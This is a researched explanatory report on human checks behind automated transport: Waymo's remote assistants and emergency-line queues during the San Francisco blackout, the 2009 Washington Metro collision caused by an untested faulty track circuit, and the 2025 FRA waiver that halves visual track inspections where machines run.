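The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, published the most widely seen figures: over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, at least 63 retrieved by hand, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked at two fires. The first figure counts stops as cars. Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Some of those stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases.

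The city's count is much smaller because it includes only reported incidents. The city recorded 42 between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks this is a serious undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

However, Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is a good result, because even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without one. But the 7,000 presumably includes crossings that a remote assistant approved, so it measures the software and the staff together, like the 99% of correct bills in the shop example. Neither the post nor the filing gives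 the number of crossings that needed a confirmation.

### Why seventy agents could not keep up

The calculation below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented except for the 70 agents, the fleet of 3,000 and the 829 cars in the blackout area. Waymo published the figure of 70 two months after the blackout, and it may have had more or fewer agents on duty that night.

Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 3,000 cars needs an agent once an hour, for 20 seconds. That is 60,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 agents busy. If the cars need help independently of one another, the number of busy agents will stay near 17 and rarely pass 30, so one agent for every 43 cars looks like more than enough.

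In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same problem within the same few minutes, so their difficulties are no longer independent. The time to clear the queue is the number of requests times the length of each, divided by the number of agents. If 1,500 cars ask for help at once, each of the 70 agents has about 21 requests to handle, which takes about 7 minutes at 20 seconds a request and about 43 minutes at two minutes a request. The average car waits about half as long as the last one.

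| Cars asking at once | Time to clear, 20 seconds each | Time to clear, 2 minutes each | Agents needed to clear the 2-minute requests in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 (every car in the blackout area) | 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 332 |
| 1,500 (half the fleet) | 7 minutes | 43 minutes | 600 |
| 5,500 (the same area if the fleet grew to 20,000) | 26 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes | 2,200 |

The last row shows the danger of adding cars without adding staff. As the software gets better at ordinary driving, cars request help less often per mile, so a company needs fewer agents per car on an average day. But it then has fewer agents per car available when every car requests help at once.

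The first row suggests that something besides the number of agents went wrong. A single round of 20-second requests from every car in the area would have been over in four minutes, but the trouble lasted for hours. Probably the requests took longer than that, and cars had to ask again when they reached another dark signal. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order of the answers matters, because releasing one car might achieve nothing until the one in front had moved. He suggested that poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also raised the possibility that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless links, in which case extra agents would not have helped, though Waymo itself blames the surge in requests.

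### The second shortage

Waymo also had too few people answering the phone. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called its emergency services hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had also faced delays on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, they made five calls totalling 38 minutes and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

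Waymo was also short of people to move cars. It said its own crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that it knew of two cars moved by emergency workers. The city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers had to move cars. Waymo therefore did most of the towing itself, while public services handled the urgent cases, when a car was in the way and nobody from Waymo had come. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they release it and a firefighter drives it away. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, described this as becoming "default roadside assistance" (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

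The numbers are small, but emergency services were unusually busy. 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day against an average of 2,785, and the fire department took 801 over 24 hours against 507. Most of these calls had nothing to do with Waymo. A disaster that stops Waymo's cars also leaves the city with fewer people free to move them.

The same dependence exists even when there is no queue. The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving before moving the car into a garage.

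### Whose failure it was

Koopman told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", meaning that the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and that the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

The timeline supports him. Waymo kept taking passengers for nearly an hour after requests surged, and for several hours after the lights went out. Its representatives told the hearing that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return, which explains some of the delay. The company's description of the blackout as a novel challenge is less convincing. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the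 time."

Smith would put more of the blame on the car's design. He thinks a car should not count as fully able to operate on its own if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) make a related point about the whole industry in *When Stopping Fails*: stopping when unsure lowers the risk of a collision but can obstruct others and pass work to emergency crews. The two diagnoses are compatible, since Waymo had built cars that needed an answer before they would move and had put more of them on the road than it could answer in a crisis.

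### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that managers can act sooner. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for fewer confirmations. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first.

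Waymo was less open about numbers. In January it refused to give the commission the count of stalled cars or a timeline, calling them trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released both three weeks later. In March it would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. It also could not say how many extra people it had hired for surges.

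The ratio was already known by then, but how long the stops lasted matters more. A few hundred three-minute stops would suggest that the queue cleared, though slowly, and the remedy would be fewer requests. Stops of 40 minutes would suggest a problem with triage or a shortage of recovery crews.

### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to go without the extra check. In the calculation, halving the requests has the same effect as doubling the staff, and it costs almost nothing to repeat as the fleet grows.

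Whether cars can safely cross without the confirmation check depends on how often agents answer "wait". If agents approve 999 crossings in 1,000, the check adds too little to justify the jam it caused. If they refuse one in 20, up to 350 of that day's 7,000 crossings might have been mistakes without the check. Waymo knows the rate but has not published it. The company has said that it introduced the confirmations early on out of caution, which suggests but does not prove that refusals are rare.

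The other remedy is more people. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies, and Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should require backup remote staff. People can deal with whatever comes up, whereas software that recognises a blackout doesn't help in a flood. But the extra staff would be expensive. If 829 cars each sent a two-minute request, clearing them all in five minutes would take nearly five times as many agents as Waymo has on duty, and most would have nothing to do on other days.

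Reducing the number of requests looks like the better remedy for questions about dark signals, but it doesn't help a dispatcher on hold or a car that cannot move. For those, Waymo needs more people, some of them in the city. California has made part of this compulsory with a 2024 law that required robotaxi companies, by 1 July 2026, to run a line on which emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco also wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city. The commission has moved more slowly. Its staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, but in August they approved the company's expansion, as CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that its objection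 lay outside what they could consider.

### Later stoppages

Three later events test parts of this. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the news site 凤凰网, the cars had lost their connection to the company's servers and were programmed to stop where they were. Other vehicles ran into the back of some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until police came. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the lost connection was the cause, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June would require cars to cope by themselves when remote assistance fails.

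On the Fourth of July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The outcome depended on how many tow trucks could get through and whether anyone had brought the cars in before their batteries ran down. Better software for dark signals or more remote agents would not have helped.

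On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. This time Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that cars still got stuck and held up traffic, but The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes only two. This is some evidence for Koopman's advice to withdraw early, which shortens the queues for answers and for tow trucks. But the storm was an easier test than the blackout, because substation fires and earthquakes come without a forecast.

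## The 2009 Washington Metro collision and the technicians who test the signals

When Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in San Francisco, the cars stopped where anyone on the street could see them. Lapses in other hidden labour can go unnoticed for years. On the Washington Metro, technicians test the signals that keep automatic trains apart. In June 2009, a faulty circuit on the Red Line passed their test.

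At about 4:58 p.m. on 22 June, a train running in automatic mode hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed the moving train's operator and eight passengers, and 52 people went to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the failure in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), using interviews, tests and the computer records of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro.

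### How a track circuit detects a train

Metro's network had about 3,000 track circuits, each covering a section of track between 39 and 1,565 feet long. A transmitter feeds a coded electrical signal into the rails at one end of the section, and a receiver detects it at the other. While the signal arrives, it holds up a relay, an electrical switch, which indicates that the section is vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay then drops, which indicates that the section is occupied.

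The design is meant to be fail-safe. A dead transmitter or a cut cable also stops the signal, so the relay drops and trains wait unnecessarily but safely. The dangerous failure is one that keeps the relay up while a train is standing there.

Equipment in a nearby control room uses the relays to set each train's speed limit. The limit is high if the track ahead is vacant and falls, to zero if necessary, if another train is close in front. In automatic mode the train speeds up and brakes to match the limit, while in manual mode the operator drives but still cannot exceed it.

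Two details of the design mattered at Fort Totten. The equipment sends speed commands only to sections that it registers as occupied, and a train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph. The equipment also uses only the current state of the relays, so if a train disappears from one section without appearing in the next, the calculation continues as if the track were clear.

### The train that disappeared

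Train 214 had six cars and was about 450 feet long. Its operator was driving by hand, against the rush-hour rules, and had slowed to about 25 mph because of a train ahead. Train 214 then entered a 738-foot section called B2-304, whose circuit had stopped detecting trains. The equipment sent it no speed command, the speed limit in the cab fell to zero, and the train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The operator assumed that the train in front was too close and waited.

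Train 112, behind train 214, had also stopped, as it should have. But once the relays no longer registered train 214, the system treated the track ahead as vacant. At 4:57:20 train 112's speed command went from 0 to 55 mph, and it set off automatically. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train, and train 112's operator could not see all of it until the trains were 470 feet apart. The operator pressed the emergency brake, but the trains still collided at 44 mph or more. Investigators calculated that braking at the first full view would have cut the speed to about 24 mph but not prevented the collision.

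Neither operator seems to have been to blame for the collision. The NTSB found that the operator of train 112 had no time to stop and, after months of reliable automatic running, little reason to doubt the system. Train 214's slow speed mattered because a faster train would have coasted out of the section, but congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much.

### The work on the circuit

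The relay stayed up because of a fault in the control room. An amplifier in the transmitter was producing stray pulses, known as parasitic oscillation. These leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver in time with the real signal. The receiver registered them as a signal from the rails.

Five days before the crash, overnight on 16–17 June, a crew had replaced an old part that connects the transmitter to the rails. To get the relay to lift with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% of its maximum, which was within its normal range. The new setting was unlucky, because in later tests the stray pulses did not hide trains at 30% or at 60%.

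The circuit then began to "bob", switching between vacant and occupied when no train was there. The crew watched two trains go through and noticed no problem, although the recorded data show that the circuit failed to detect the first. The crew leader reported the bobbing by phone and the crew went off duty. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 a.m., but nobody acted on it in the five days before the crash. Managers reviewed repairs from a list of incident tickets, and this order had no ticket. The crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains." In those five days, technicians finished nine other repair orders, mostly for faults that stopped controllers from setting routes.

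A second crew, who did not know about the work order, came to do the routine quarterly test on 17 or 18 June (the NTSB gives both dates). The circuit passed, and the bobbing cleared while they were looking into it, so they did not report it to the maintenance desk.

Bobbing was a distraction, because a false "occupied" is a safe error. The dangerous error is a circuit stuck on "vacant", which looks the same as a healthy circuit when the track is empty. Based on Metro's usual timetable, more than 1,000 trains crossed B2-304 between the repair and the crash, and the circuit failed to detect almost all of them. Each undetected train lost its speed command for a moment, coasted into the next section and continued normally. Operators were used to brief losses in heavy traffic, and there is no record that any operator reported one there.

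### The test that nobody was using

Metro had a warning on 7 June 2005, when trains backed up in the tunnel near Rosslyn station, in Virginia, and one stopped on a 900-foot section of track whose circuit failed to detect it. The operator of the next train noticed that the train was not slowing and stopped it about 50 feet short of the first. That train then moved up into the same section and also went undetected, and the operator of the train behind it stopped about 20 feet short. An engineer working on another problem heard of the emergency braking only by chance.

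The engineers never established the cause, but they produced two safeguards. The first was a stronger version of the shunt test, in which a technician lays a conductor across the rails to imitate an axle and checks that the relay drops. Under the usual test, written in 1982, technicians placed the conductor only near the transmitter. A bulletin in June 2005 warned that a circuit could pass there and still fail to detect a train in the middle, and it required technicians to test halfway along as well. A bulletin in October 2006 required them to test at three positions whenever crews fitted the new make of part to an old circuit, as they did at Fort Totten.

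| Position of the conductor | 1982 test | 2005 bulletin | 2006 bulletin | B2-304, tested after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the transmitter | Required | Required | Required | Detected |
| Middle | – | Required | Required | Not detected |
| Near the receiver | – | – | Required | Detected on and off |

The investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, including people from both crews. All had been working on the signals in 2005, and none knew of that year's bulletin. The supervisor knew of the 2006 bulletin but thought it covered only a different type of part. The leader of the first crew said the crew had tested three places out of personal preference. Since the circuit consistently failed in the middle afterwards, the NTSB concluded that the crew could not have tested there.

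The paperwork explains much of this. Metro had sent out bulletins but had not changed the 1982 procedure that technicians worked from. The form for recording tests had boxes for the two ends but not the middle. A revised procedure had been in draft since December 2008. After a fatal collision in 1996, Metro had adopted a rule that staff must sign for bulletins, but it kept the signatures for only two years and did not check whether staff had understood the bulletins or changed how they worked. A superintendent admitted that distribution in 2005 and 2006 had probably been "uneven".

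The engineers' second safeguard was a program that searched the records for trains the track circuits had failed to detect. A four-car train cannot clear a section within three seconds of entering the next one, so if a section is recorded as vacant that quickly, its circuit has probably stopped detecting the train. Engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then handed it to the maintenance department and advised running it monthly. Some managers said that staff had done so, but Metro could not produce any records of this.

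### Eight thousand alarms a week

The control room received warnings about B2-304. Its software raised an alarm whenever a circuit seemed to register a train wrongly, which happened about 8,000 times a week across the network. About 5,000 of these alarms were for false "occupied" readings and 3,000 for false "vacant" ones. Metro classed both as minor, so if nobody acknowledged an alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

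The software also removed "ghost trains", false images that bobbing circuits had created on the controllers' screens. If every sign of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software deleted its image without an alarm. It did this more than 1,000 times a week. The same rule applied to a real train on a dead circuit.

The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision, which seems right. No one can investigate an alarm every minute or so, and Metro had not told controllers what to do about these alarms. But a weekly count of alarms by circuit would probably have put B2-304 near the top of the list. About 100 circuits produced most of the 8,000 weekly alarms, an average of no more than 80 each. If B2-304 raised one alarm for every train it failed to detect, it raised about 1,000 in five days.

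### Why the lapse did not show

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the circuit's equipment and Metro's failure to make sure that technicians everywhere used the stronger test, which would have found the fault. It said the contributing factors included Metro's lack of a safety culture, its poor monitoring of the train control system, weak outside oversight and the manufacturer's failure to provide a maintenance plan that could detect stray signals.

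The automatic brakes, the speed display in the cab and the map in the control room were meant to be separate layers of protection, but they all relied on the same relays, so an error in one relay made them all wrong at once. In the shunt test, by contrast, a technician knew that something was on the rails and could check whether the relay registered it. Amazon's sampling of its shop receipts is the same kind of work.

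As with that sampling, nothing visible happens when the test lapses, and on a railway this can go on for a very long time. According to records, the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988, 17 years before anyone noticed. A collision happens only if a train stops entirely inside the bad section while another follows, and the second operator sees it too late. Each day without a collision made the testing look adequate, and the people who might have objected had no way of knowing that it wasn't.

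The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later chose the crash as the first case study in a series on safety culture. The case study, *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011), highlights the unused test. The crash is relevant to nuclear plants because they depend heavily on tests of equipment that rarely has to work.

### Would better equipment have been enough?

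A lot of evidence supports the simpler explanation that Metro had bad equipment and should have bought better. Some of the modules, the units that hold the transmitters and receivers, dated from the 1970s, and the amplifier design was known to be prone to stray oscillation. On another circuit near Fort Totten, crews spent 20 months changing parts and adjusting power, but it kept failing to detect trains. The failures stopped only when Metro replaced the modules in August 2009. The modules for circuit B2-304 were due for replacement the week of the crash. The manufacturer's maintenance checks would not have revealed the stray pulses, however carefully technicians followed them.

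The evidence is against technicians' more specific suspicion that the new parts did not work properly with the old modules. When Metro tested 1,482 circuits in late 2009, it found stray pulses passing between transmitter and receiver in 82, all made up entirely of original-make parts. Only eight had pulses strong enough for Metro to require a correction. Twenty-six circuits that mixed the two makes detected trains properly. The NTSB still wanted the old modules permanently removed from service because it considered any such pulses an unacceptable risk.

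New modules would very likely have prevented this crash, but they aren't enough in general. An upgrade set off the failure, because the new part led the crew to raise the power, and new equipment has to be tested like any other. Designers can also protect only against faults they have thought of. A 1980 study of how Metro trains might collide had left out failures in the components of the train control system. Laying an electrical conductor across the rails in the middle of track circuit B2-304 would have exposed the fault, even though nobody there had heard of parasitic oscillation.

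A better argument for technology is that a computer could check every circuit all the time, whereas a technician visits once a quarter and can miss faults that come and go. The Rosslyn circuit started working again when engineers cut a cable tie, and it might well have passed a test while it was working. The NTSB recommended continuous automatic checks. But Metro already had a program that could find lost trains, and like the stronger test, it fell out of use because Metro lacked people with clear instructions to run it and act on the results. After the crash, Metro ran it twice a day, and an engineer had two hours to review each report.

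### Driving by hand, and the return to automatic operation

After the crash, Metro ordered operators to drive every train by hand until it could be sure of the control system. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not fix the fault. A manually driven train gets its speed limit from the same track circuits, so an operator behind an undetected train would also have seen 55 mph on the display. The benefit was that the operator could decide whether to drive that fast. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that automatic operation did not cause the crash, which is true in that the failure was in train detection.

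Metro's direct remedy was more testing. It adopted the shunt test with placements at both ends and in the middle, wrote a new procedure for finding stray pulses with an oscilloscope, and trained its technicians to use it. It also planned six more routine tests, including tests of signal strength and distortion. The NTSB objected that the oscilloscope test would be done only "as directed" and asked for a regular schedule, a fair concern given what had happened to the 2005 test.

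Manual driving lasted more than 15 years. According to Vantuono, in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, automatic operation returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Yellow and Green lines on 23 May 2025 and to the other three on 15 June. WMATA said in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) that the change followed training, testing and the agreement of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the independent body that now oversees Metro's safety. The weaker committee that oversaw Metro in 2009 could not enter Metro's property without permission or force it to fix anything.

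Early results from automatic operation were mixed. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) reported about 220 cases of Red Line trains overshooting their stopping point between December and April, compared with 144 on the whole network in 2023. In April a safety watchdog advised against extending automatic operation to other lines. The Green and Yellow lines then had 25 overruns in their first ten days, against 40 on the Red Line, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). This is weak evidence of improvement because it covers only ten days and compares different lines. Overrun counts also measure where trains stop at platforms, so they are little help in judging whether the circuits detect trains. Metro reported in June that automatic trains had passed no red signals since December.

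WMSC's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) records that operators on the Red, Yellow and Green lines had to complete training in automatic operation and carry a sticker on their badge to prove it. They still work the doors and watch the track. WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines* reports that they also take over the driving in bad weather, around construction and when trains in both directions share one track.

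A track circuit was down at Shaw-Howard U station on 25 August 2025. Inspectors played back an hour of radio traffic to check that staff were following the rules for automatic operation, according to WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025). Operators now drive by hand mainly in difficult conditions, and they get less practice at it than they did before automatic operation returned.

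## Human track inspectors and automated track inspection on US railways

The stronger signal test on the Washington Metro lapsed because managers did not make sure that technicians used it. US freight railways, by contrast, are openly cutting human checks. Trains can now carry machines that measure the track, and railways that use them want to send inspectors out less often. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, agreed to let them halve most routine inspections on lines where a machine runs every month. The track workers' union objects that the machine does not check for most kinds of defect.

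### What the inspector and the machine look for

Track inspectors walk the line or drive it in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck that can also run on rails. They look for bad ties (the beams under the rails), loose fasteners, faulty joints, poor drainage and problems in the ballast, the bed of stone that holds the track in place. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Visual track inspections* requires these inspections twice a week on faster main lines, and on slower ones that carry regular passenger trains or more than 10 million tons of traffic a year. Inspectors decide how fast to drive, except over turnouts and crossings, where the limit is 5 mph, and may check two tracks at once. Switches also need a monthly inspection on foot. An inspector who finds a defect must start dealing with it immediately, and the railway must inspect the track as soon as possible after a flood or severe storm.

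An automated track geometry measurement system uses optical and motion sensors on a locomotive or railcar to measure how far apart the rails are, how straight and level they run, and whether one is higher than the other. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), it measures the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches. An inspector with good hand tools might get within a sixteenth of an inch, but an eighth is more likely. The system also measures close to a loaded wheel, so it can detect track that looks sound when empty but shifts under a train.

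The newest automated inspection systems ride on ordinary freight trains without a crew of their own. A trained employee reviews the readings and discards errors, such as a false reading at a frog, the piece of track where one rail crosses another. Someone then has to verify each remaining defect on the ground.

### Two ways of counting defects

The Association of American Railroads, the railways' trade body, claims in its *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) that automated inspection identified 200 times as many defects as visual inspections in one test. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union, says inspectors find many times more than automated inspection does. Both claims can be true because the two sides count different things.

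Figures that BMWED took from two railways' filings in 2026 show the difference during a baseline period, before the railways cut their inspections.

| | All defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Defects found by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The union compares the first column with the last, a ratio of about 10 to 1 on BNSF. But the machine is designed to detect only geometry defects, and it found more than four times as many of those as BNSF's inspectors and twice as many as Union Pacific's. The inspectors also found nearly 7,000 defects of other kinds on BNSF.

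On BNSF, inspectors found at least 42 "multiclass drop" defects, while the machine found only 10. These are the worst geometry defects, which require trains to slow by two or more of the regulator's speed classes. One possible reason for the difference is that an inspector passes eight or nine times a month and can find faults that develop between the machine's runs.

Unions also count types of defect. Tony Cardwell, BMWED's president, told Congress that inspectors look for 27 types and that the machine detects about 27% of them. Another rail union, SMART-TD (2025), quoted his testimony to the regulator. *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from TTD, a federation of transport unions, counts 23 types. Neither count measures how dangerous each type is, and a few types could cause most derailments. The Federal Railroad Administration's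 *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) puts the damage from accidents caused by geometry defects at over $191.6 million in ten years.

The railways' association and the union disagree about whether the machines justify fewer visits by inspectors, but they agree on more than their figures suggest. The association says that people are better at judging frogs, turnouts and vegetation. In 2021 the union agreed that the machines found more defects than visual inspections did, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. The Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) that no combination of existing machines could detect every defect its rules cover.

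### What the test programmes could show

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let BNSF test automated track inspection with fewer visits by human inspectors on lines in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. Five other large freight railways then ran their own programmes. Each programme was divided into phases. The railway ran automated inspections more often, and if its safety figures stayed within agreed limits, it could move to a phase with fewer visits. FRA inspectors examined the track at the start and later checked reported defects on the ground. The railways had planned on 12 to 18 months, but all of them needed longer.

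| Railway | Length of programme | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 28 months | Completed all five phases |
| Norfolk Southern | 18 months | Third of three phases |
| Canadian National | 31 months | Third of four phases |
| Union Pacific | 29 months | Second of two phases |
| CSX | 32 months | Second of three phases, without ever going below two visits a week |
| Canadian Pacific | 27 months | Second phase, after dropping a planned third |

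By November 2021 no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test lines. BNSF later applied the method to its Southern Transcon line between Chicago and Los Angeles, and told the FRA that there were 63% fewer geometry defects per 100 miles in three months of 2021 than in 2020.

These results are good evidence for running the machine, since a railway that finds and repairs geometry defects early will have fewer of them. They are much weaker evidence for cutting visits. The main danger of fewer visits is that other defects will be missed, and a derailment caused by a bad joint would not count against the geometry record. Several railways never went below the legal minimum number of visits, so they didn't test the cut. The railways also proposed the programmes, including which lines to use, and had a reason to maintain those lines well, because a poor defect rate would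 have delayed the next phase. The FRA analysed the data in 2023 and concluded only that the machines had shown "potential safety benefits".

### What the railways asked for and what they got

BNSF won permission in 2021 to continue with fewer visits by inspectors on its test lines and the Southern Transcon. The FRA then refused to let it expand further, and BNSF went to court. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals called the refusal "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which favours the technology. Meanwhile a working group of railways, unions and officials met 11 times over five years without agreeing on a rule.

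In October 2024 the FRA proposed a rule of its own, which would have made machine inspections compulsory on most major lines while keeping all existing visits by human inspectors. It wrote that the machine "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". Railways would have had to act within an hour of the machine passing over a defect, and the FRA expected them to hire 94 more maintenance workers to do so.

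In April 2025, under a new administration, the railways' association asked for a waiver of the existing rules instead. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) received 34 comments. Twelve senators, the unions and working track inspectors opposed the request, and the inspectors described what experience adds, especially at switches. On 5 December the FRA (2025) granted part of the request.

| | Railways' request | FRA's decision |
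|---|---|---|
| Visits to lines that now get two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a multiclass drop defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| If defect rates exceed the limits | Normal visits resume after two bad months | Normal visits resume the following week |

The limits are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. Railways must also report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours and submit monthly data, which the FRA will publish. The waiver lasts five years, and after the first year the FRA will consider allowing even fewer visits.

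These safeguards are much stricter than what the railways wanted. The FRA also foresaw that a railway might slow all its trains before the machine passes, so that fewer readings count as defects, and then lift the restriction without repairing anything. But the time allowed for action starts only once an employee has reviewed the reading, and the FRA requires only that the review be prompt. Under the 2024 proposal, the time would have started when the machine passed.

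A more serious gap is that the limits cover only what the machine measures. If ties and joints deteriorated on a line with good geometry, the railway would have to report the defects its inspectors found, but it would not automatically have to restore the second weekly visit. BNSF's 2021 waiver did include a measure of defects found by visual inspection.

Averaging can also hide clusters of defects. Each railway proposes how to group its lines for the calculation. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX put 40 subdivisions, with about 4,500 miles of track, into one group. That group could have 90 geometry defects at once and stay within the limit, even if many of them were on the same stretch. The advantage of a large group is that all of it goes back to two visits a week if it fails.

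### How a better machine can leave more defects in the track

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a line develops 100 geometry defects and 400 other defects in a year. With two visits a week, inspectors catch 40% of the geometry defects and 70% of the others before they become dangerous. The railway then introduces automated inspection and halves the visits. Automated inspection raises the share of geometry defects caught in time to 80%, but inspectors catch only 50% of the others.

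| | Geometry defects caught | Other defects caught | Total caught | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two visits a week, no machine | 40 | 280 | 320 | 180 |
| One visit a week and the machine | 80 | 200 | 280 | 220 |
| Two visits a week and the machine | 80 | 280 | 360 | 140 |

The railway could truthfully report that it had doubled its detection of geometry defects, although 40 more defects in total now go uncaught. If inspectors still caught 60% of the other defects, the total caught would not change. At 50%, the railway catches 40 more geometry defects and 80 fewer of the others, which could still be worthwhile if a geometry defect is more than twice as likely to cause a derailment. Whether the real exchange is worthwhile depends on how much inspectors miss when they visit half as often, and on how dangerous the different defects are. The FRA gives neither figure in its decision.

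The real proportions may be less favourable. On BNSF, inspectors found about eight non-geometry defects for every geometry defect found by any method. If defects arose in that proportion, a fall of only five points in the share of non-geometry defects caught would cancel the machine's 40-point gain on geometry, though many of the non-geometry defects may be minor.

### The first months of the waiver

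Union Pacific began making fewer visits on 29 March 2026, and BNSF did the same on its southern lines on 5 April. CSX's waiver started on 1 July and Norfolk Southern's on 2 August.

BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that inspectors found about 3,573 defects in the first month and the machine found 454. The union's website gives smaller numbers for what seems to be the same period, so the totals are rough. The letter also reports that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested by the machine and Union Pacific more than 100, and that three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects. Untested miles are a serious problem because a line that misses its machine run and gets half its inspector visits has less of both kinds of inspection than before.

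The union cites its totals as proof that the machine cannot replace inspectors. The totals do show that inspectors are still needed, but the railways had not proposed to eliminate them. A better test of the cut is whether inspectors found fewer defects when they inspected half as often. On Union Pacific, they found 645 defects in the baseline period and about 610 in the first month of the waiver, a drop of only 5%.

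Halving the number of visits may hardly change how many defects inspectors find, because a defect that would have been found on a skipped visit is usually still there on the next one. But each defect stays in the track for longer. If an inspector always spots a defect at the first opportunity, going from two visits a week to one raises the average wait from under two days to three and a half. The monthly reports don't have to show how long defects waited, so a steady count of defects is less reassuring than it looks.

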